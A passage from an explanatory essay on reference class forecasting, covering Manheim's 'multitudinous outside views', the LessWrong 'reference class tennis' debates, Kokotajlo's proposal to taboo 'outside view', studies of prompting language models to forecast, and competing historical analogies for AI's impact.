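where $y_i$ is the revenue of an earlier film and $s_i$ is its similarity to the new one. If three earlier films made $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the forecast is $62 million, while a plain average would give $100 million. The method beat regression models. This is some evidence for weights against Manheim's doubts, but film is a favourable field for it, with many past releases and a common measure of success.

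### Telling language models to use base rates

Developers now give AI forecasters the standard advice to start with the outside view. A prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, tells the model to do this by finding the base rate for "the relevant reference class", which implies that there is only one.

There is little evidence that such instructions help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared dozens of prompts with a plain control. Telling models to start with the base rate lowered the Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning raised it by 0.03, which was significantly worse. A prompt asking for multiple reference classes, which is close to a direct test of Manheim's advice, made no significant difference.

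Models have improved a lot since that test. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that the choice of model matters most, but it also finds that good scaffolding (the research steps and instructions built around a model) helped about as much as nine months of progress in a tournament in autumn 2025. Scaffolding includes much more than base rates, so we can't infer much about reference classes from this result.

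*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which models estimated how likely scientific hypotheses were to be supported. Half of the hypotheses were supported. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave the supported hypothesis a higher probability than the unsupported one in about three out of four pairs, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than if they had always answered 50%. Instructing models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies) but made them worse at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, even though the researchers had supplied the correct base rate.

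### When there are many predictions to check

Roth and Tolbert's hospital example shows how a large number of outcomes can settle a disagreement between models. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* explains why the procedure has to work. The patients on whom two models differ by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ fall into two groups, those for whom the first model gives the higher risk and those for whom the second does. In the larger group, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the true readmission rate must be more than $\varepsilon/2$ from at least one of them.

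Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by the squared error in the group's average, multiplied by the group's share of all patients. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. In Roth and Tolbert's example, with a tolerance of five percentage points, they stop after at most about 800 rounds.

The number of records needed doesn't depend on how much the hospital knows about each patient, but it rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks, in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. Halving the tolerance takes about 11 times as many records, or roughly 380,000 instead of 34,000. For a forecaster with 300 resolved questions, the same formula guarantees only that two methods will come within about 19 points of each other on about 81% of questions. This is a worst case, and two sensible methods might agree with far fewer records, but a personal track record is still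 a weak way to choose between them.

Company finances provide far more cases. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) used historical data to test different ways of choosing similar companies and kept the one that forecast best. For one company, the resulting distribution implied only about a 15% chance that actual growth would fall within the range of analysts' forecasts.

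Clinical trials also produce many outcomes, and researchers have used them to study how people choose reference classes. In a method called human forests, described in a grant summary on Grantome, forecasters build their own reference classes from a database of past trials, and the frequencies in those classes become their forecasts. The project set out to compare human forests with random forests, algorithms that learn from data how to divide up the cases. It planned experiments on whether cancer treatments would advance, and *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to COVID-19 trials. This design can separate skill at choosing classes from skill at adjusting a base rate, which ordinary forecasting tournaments mix together.

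*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, since a forecaster can choose a method that is calibrated on whichever sets of cases matter to them. That works for an insurer, who cares about the total cost of thousands of policies. But a forecaster estimating Kim Jong-un's risk of dying within ten years still has to decide whether the set that matters is North Korean men, dictators or the Kim family. Checks on large groups can't settle that, because two models can make the same predictions for nearly everyone and pass every such check while one puts Kim's risk at 5% and the other at 33%.

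## Reference-class tennis and the proposal to drop the phrase "outside view"

Freedom to choose a reference class causes the most trouble in arguments, because each side can choose a class that supports its own conclusion. LessWrong members were discussing this eleven years before Manheim's essay. The forum user taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, started from a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. Someone who can't judge a scientific dispute can therefore just find out which side is mainstream. taw tried this on climate science and found three classes with different verdicts:

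- Mainstream science is usually right, so climate scientists probably are too.
- Highly politicised science is far more often completely wrong, so the contrarians have a reasonable chance.
- Scientific-sounding predictions of doom have, according to taw, always failed, so climate scientists are almost certainly wrong.

taw used the second class to judge how much the climate would change and the third to judge how much people would suffer, but saw no clear reason to prefer any of the three. With enough thought, taw wrote, a person could find other plausible classes "each leading to any conclusion you desire".

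Commenters also disagreed about how accurate the forecasts in each class had been. One said that forecasts of overpopulation and overfishing had been largely right about the physical process and wrong about people's ability to adapt. taw replied that the core of those forecasts was the suffering, which hadn't happened. Another commenter asked when scientists, as opposed to journalists, had ever agreed that catastrophic overpopulation was coming. So the base rate depended on which forecasts counted as science and which part of a forecast had to come true for it to count as correct. Global temperatures have since risen broadly as mainstream models projected, so the first class gave the best answer on the physical question.

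Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes end in "a game of reference class tennis". He suspected that people begin with an intuition and then defend it by pointing to cases that look similar. His own rule was to stop comparing cases and study the causes at work in the one under dispute.

One commenter objected that this is often too difficult. If well-funded cranks insisted that gold atoms have 78 protons instead of 79, a bright sixteen-year-old could only judge which side was more credible. Yudkowsky answered that she should then work out whose experimental reports to trust. That is reasonable, but it means judging people by their track records instead of studying atoms. Most people are in the same position on climate science.

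taw had a different objection, that people are "just spectacularly bad at inside view analysis", so even a fairly bad reference class will beat the best causal reasoning they can realistically manage. Yudkowsky pointed to what he called the weak inside view, which uses causes only to make rough, qualitative predictions about very large changes. taw asked for evidence that this does better than chance. Hanson was sceptical too, and suggested collecting past disputes, recording what each style of reasoning would have predicted, and checking who turned out to be right. He noted that this would itself be an outside view of the question.

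The Good Judgment Project's training results give some reason to think taw was too pessimistic, since practice in causal reasoning helped about as much as practice with comparison classes. But the tournament questions resolved fairly soon, so the results provide little evidence about causal reasoning over decades.

taw allowed one exception. The problem doesn't arise if people agree on the class in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public projects. A city and its contractor can agree to compare a new tram line with earlier tram lines before either has seen the figures. In a dispute about climate change or AI, everyone already knows which conclusion each class supports, so agreeing on the class is nearly as hard as agreeing on the conclusion.

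### Farming, factories and AI

The last example in *Multitudinous Outside Views* is the impact of AI over the next decade. Manheim thought Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. He thought Yudkowsky might compare it with the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of computing. Manheim presented both as guesses, and neither matches what Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves wrote very well.

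In his best-known argument about AI, Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years. Another speed-up of the same size, about sixtyfold, would cut the doubling time to three months. That is a much bigger change than one would expect from Manheim's reference class, but Manheim asked only about the next decade, and Hanson might use a different class for that.

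Yudkowsky has mostly declined to use a reference class for AI. He recommended causal analysis in 2009 and defended the weak inside view again in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. That paper uses evolution as evidence about how much ability a better brain brings, not as a reference class. The milestones Manheim lists on his behalf, from "ant-level intelligence at navigation" in the mid-2000s to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, are points on a single trend, so they have no base rate.

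Ben Garfinkel noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought in 1990 that machines had recently reached insect level, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated this to the 1970s, and that people were announcing it again in the late 2010s. Garfinkel treated these claims as a class of unreliable impressions and doubted the latest one. Another commenter replied that Bostrom had probably just meant "pretty dumb", in which case his remark didn't belong in the class. Garfinkel accepted that this was possible.

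In May 2026 Manheim himself compared AI to earlier technological revolutions. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (Manheim, 2026) argues that the largest ones harmed most of the people who lived through them, even though later generations gained. He says that farming led to roughly ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, and that death rates rose in Britain's industrial towns in the mid-nineteenth century. He expects AI to have a harmful period too. He gives 2 to 1 odds that, if superintelligent AI has led to a reasonably good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it clearly did more harm than good for a time.

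Farming and industry had given Manheim the idea, so he couldn't use them as an independent test of it. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and its list added writing, metallurgy, and a combined entry for electricity, computing, and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term effects, it listed mostly benefits. He then asked whether there was "a plausible case" that each had been net negative for most people affected at first, and it gave one for all five. Manheim discloses both questions, calls the second leading, and adds that ChatGPT's exposure to his earlier work biases the answers further. Asking ChatGPT for the case against a technology will usually produce one, so the three extra examples add little evidence.

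The essay also lists technologies that helped people from the start, including vaccines, sanitation and infection control, and arguably refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. Including them changes the forecast a lot. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, gives

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

when an outcome has occurred in $k$ of $n$ cases. Taking Manheim's verdict on each technology as correct, the rule gives:

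| Reference class | Harmful at first | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| ChatGPT's five transformations | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| The five and the six beneficial technologies | 5 of 11 | 46% |

Manheim's 2-to-1 odds are equivalent to a probability of 67%. He sets the beneficial technologies aside because he thinks they help people directly, while technologies that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful first. He is using a causal model to choose a reference class, as he had described in 2020. He also applied this model to single cases. He disagreed with ChatGPT's suggestion that the printing press had been beneficial from the start, because religious conflict and propaganda followed it.

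Manheim points out that the cases are so few and so different that a forecaster's beliefs about what is changing "could easily overwhelm the base rate". He also mentions an alternative reference class, the emergence of a new and smarter species, but doesn't say which is better.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with a new species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. Like Manheim, they also compare it with the Industrial Revolution. The main lesson they draw from past technological revolutions is that new technology spreads slowly, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They expect harms such as inequality, but think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies.

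Manheim says he accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI and disagrees only with their prediction. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor look at how fast earlier technologies spread, Manheim looks at how people fared while those technologies spread, and Hanson looks at how much economic growth sped up. A technology could spread slowly and still make life worse for people living through the change.

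The length of the harmful period is just as uncertain. Manheim puts it at 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry, and suggests that for AI it might be a single terrible year. Dividing by a hundred again gives one year, but that extrapolates from only two data points. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace and Manheim is right about the harm, the harmful period could last for decades.

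Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position. One heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reads "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called AI transformative and said they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. This argument is closer to the causal analysis Yudkowsky recommended in 2009, and people can check it by seeing whether trials get faster.

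*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the "normal technology" category altogether. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring much greater changes than the essay allows for.

### What "outside view" had come to mean

Manheim's 2026 class has two to five members, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would probably call it an analogy. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo asks people to stop using the phrases "outside view" and "inside view" and to name their actual method instead. Two years earlier he had summarised the tournament evidence and urged people to use the outside view far more. By 2021 he thought the term did more harm than good among the people he discussed AI with, because it had come to cover many methods besides reference classes.

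| What the forecaster does | Kokotajlo's term |
|---|---|
| Counts how often something happened in similar cases | Reference class forecasting |
| Draws on a few looser parallels | Analogy |
| Extends a past trend | Trend extrapolation |
| Combines the results of several methods | Foxy aggregation |
| Moves an estimate to offset a suspected bias | Bias correction |
| Adopts the view of experts, markets or the public | Deference |
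| Doubts a claim because it sounds strange | Anti-weirdness heuristic |
| Starts from a low probability, whatever its source | Priors |

His list of things people called the inside view was just as mixed. It included detailed causal models, expert knowledge, vivid imagination and trust in a few chosen people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model for when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both lists.

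Kokotajlo has three complaints about the phrase. First, listeners can't tell how the speaker reached the conclusion. Someone who says that an event is unlikely "on the outside view" may be relying on a dataset or may simply find the idea weird.

His second complaint is that the phrase encourages a method in which people collect some outside views, add inside views only if they feel like experts, and weight them all by intuition. Kokotajlo says Tetlock does not advise this. One commenter thought it sounded very similar to Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not just experts, and that superforecasters often begin by breaking a question into parts, which already requires thinking about how the subject works. He conceded elsewhere that the method is probably better than intuition alone.

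The third complaint is that calling other methods "the outside view" gives them credibility that comes from the use of reference classes. A forecaster who thinks projects usually run late might double their estimate of the time until advanced AI arrives and call that the outside view. But this forecaster has guessed the size of the correction, while the original research based its correction for optimism on how late similar projects had been.

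*Multitudinous outside views* gives some support to these complaints. Its outside view in finance is to trust the market, which Kokotajlo would call deference. Trusting the market worked fairly well for Tesla, but the evidence for doing so doesn't come from experiments on reference classes.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Kokotajlo estimated that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, but he based this on "fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations". Garfinkel had rarely found the term confusing, because in his experience people who used it usually mentioned the trend or expert survey they had in mind.

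Garfinkel also thought most of the methods were alike in relying on patterns or statistics and avoiding causal models of the thing being forecast. Even the anti-weirdness heuristic can be read as a reference class. For example, someone handed a flyer saying that politicians are hoarding a quantum cure for cancer can reject it because such flyers are nearly always wrong. Kokotajlo replied that a loose resemblance between methods doesn't show that evidence for one applies to the others.

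The essay opens with a disagreement that depends on the same distinction. Someone had told Kokotajlo that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI ability once machines match humans), so any forecast of one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because reference classes work best when there are many past cases. A commenter defended the remark, saying that without examples people also lack good models, perhaps even more than they lack good reference classes. Kokotajlo answered that engineers used detailed models to reach the Moon, with no earlier landings to count. His example shows that models can work in new situations, but the engineers could test their parts and calculations in advance, and it is less clear how far anyone can do that for a takeoff.

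### Would different words help?

Manheim and Kokotajlo describe separate problems. Manheim points out that reference class forecasting allows many possible classes, and Kokotajlo that people use "outside view" to refer to many different methods. A forecaster who follows Kokotajlo's advice and says that they are using a reference class forecast still has to choose the class. If they follow Manheim's advice and consult several models, they might still not tell listeners what kind of models they used.

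Yudkowsky predicted that people would respond to Kokotajlo by relabelling whatever they were already doing as "reference class forecasting". They would pick a class that gave the answer they wanted and claim Tetlock's authority for it. The same reply included his rule for telling a reference class from an analogy, which led Kokotajlo to add "analogy" to his list of terms. Kokotajlo still thought the change of words would help, because the term "reference class" makes it natural to ask which class the speaker used and why it is the best one.

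The 2009 thread suggests he was only partly right. taw named all three classes, and commenters questioned them, but the argument continued. Naming the class makes a bad choice easier to challenge, but it doesn't settle disagreements about which cases are similar.

Luke Muehlhauser had proposed the smaller change in 2013 of saying "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead of "the outside view". He argued that "the" makes people overconfident in one reference class and can end a conversation too early. In support, he cited a study reporting that gender-neutral language reduces male bias in people's associations. Years later, a commenter warned that the study probably hadn't survived psychology's replication crisis, though they had not checked. Another commenter compared the change to mathematicians saying "an algebraic closure" because there are several and someone has to choose one.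 Garfinkel also favoured dropping "the", and admitted that he had relied too heavily on one reference class in a post about the future of democracy.

Muehlhauser's wording helps with Manheim's problem, since "an outside view" reminds people that there are others. It does little for Kokotajlo's problem, because someone who uses the phrase might still be deferring to experts, extending a trend or reacting to a claim's weirdness.

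A later review on LessWrong called Kokotajlo's essay well written but "way too strong/absolutist". The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely useful and pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but nobody needs to ban those words. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word originally meant to stop using it temporarily in order to work out what one means by it, but Kokotajlo had asked people to give up "outside view" permanently. The reviewer preferred that speakers consider being more specific and that listeners ask when they aren't, and said the slogan "taboo outside view" had tended to do harm in conversation.

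Kokotajlo called the milder version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He said other people had found the slogan helpful, asked the reviewer for examples of the harm, and suggested that a poll of the community would ideally settle whether people had taken the ban too far.
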